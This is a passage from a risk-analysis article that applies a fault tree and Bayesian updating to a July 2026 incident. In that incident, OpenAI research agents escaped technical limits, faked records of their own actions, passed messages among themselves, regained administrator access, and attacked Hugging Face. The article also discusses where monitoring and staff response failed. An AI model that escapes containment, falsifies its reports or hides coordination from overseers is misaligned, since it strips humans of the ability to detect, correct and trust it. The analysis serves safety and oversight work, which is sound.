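| One trial, containment worked | 0.002 | 0.0045 |
| One trial, containment untested | 0.002 | 0.0050 |
| One trial, developer's containment failed, outsiders stepped in | 0.001 | 0.0030 |
| 700 independent trials, containment worked | 0.002 | 0.0014 |
| 700 independent trials, containment untested | 0.002 | 0.098 |
| C persists, containment worked | 0.0153 | 0.135 |
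| C persists, containment untested | 0.0153 | 0.193 |

The last two rows depend mostly on the assumption that C persists. If C instead had a fresh 5% chance of being true each year, the estimate would stay at 0.0153. OpenAI stopped using the research model on 25 July, so C may no longer be true. But C may also reflect how OpenAI trains its models, in which case the next one could have the same problem. If there is a 50% chance that C carries over, and otherwise its probability returns to 0.05, the branch comes to 0.075.

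The prior for C matters nearly as much. Suppose the overall probabilities of E1, E2 and E3 stay the same, along with their probabilities when C holds. If containment worked, a prior of 0.01 for C gives a posterior of 0.032 after the intrusion, and a prior of 0.1 gives 0.23. An analyst who thought of C only because of the intrusion would also have to guess the prior they would have given it beforehand, and hindsight could easily make that guess too high.

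The one-trial figures follow from the tree's rules, but independence is hard to defend after an incident in which the same skills helped agents escape their limits and tamper with their records. The figures with C have a more realistic structure, but their size is much less certain. Their direction is easier to defend, because what happened is about 17 times as likely if C holds as if it does not. Anyone who took C seriously before July 2026 should now consider it more likely.

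### Facts that would narrow the range

The estimate for E2 depends on how many attempts the technical limits blocked. OpenAI mentions a few, including one agent's failed first try at reaching the internet, but gives no total. If the limits had blocked 99 serious attempts and let one through, the estimate would be 2/110, or 0.018 per attempt, instead of 0.18. The agents were persistent, though, and at that rate an agent that makes 100 independent attempts has a 0.84 probability of getting through at least once.

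The estimate for E1 depends on how many comparable evaluations had no incident. If the intrusion was the only serious attempt in 20 such evaluations, the Beta(2, 8) prior becomes Beta(3, 27), and the estimate is 0.1 per evaluation. But OpenAI would have to search its old records before counting the other 19 as incident-free, because agents had been leaving each other messages for weeks before incident responders understood what was happening. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. A log used for the fault tree would also have to include the runs without incidents.

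Even a complete log might not be accurate. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had faked a record of their own actions. All the fakes they found were small tests, but they could not rule out more convincing ones. They also had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack.

The estimate depends most on whether later models share condition C. One worrying sign is that on 19 July, agents running on a different internal model used material left behind by the earlier agents to regain administrator access to the shared service. This model had different final training but came from the same family as OpenAI's next public model, Astra. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common during one of the research model's training runs.

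There is some evidence on the other side. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products can make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym. It also says that its new monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so catching the same behaviour is a fairly easy test. Results from new models would be more informative. If C has a probability of 0.468, a year without a serious attempt would lower that probability to 0.17 and reduce the branch's probability from 0.135 to 0.051.

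The exercise is useful even to someone who trusts none of these figures, because it shows that E3 combines several events that can turn out differently. Monitoring may fail to detect an attack, staff may know about it but not stop it, and the company under attack may fail to defend itself. On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring detected the agents, but staff let them continue. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face, but Hugging Face detected and ended it. If each of these were a separate event, an analyst could record two failures by OpenAI and one success by Hugging Face, instead of crediting OpenAI with containing its agents.
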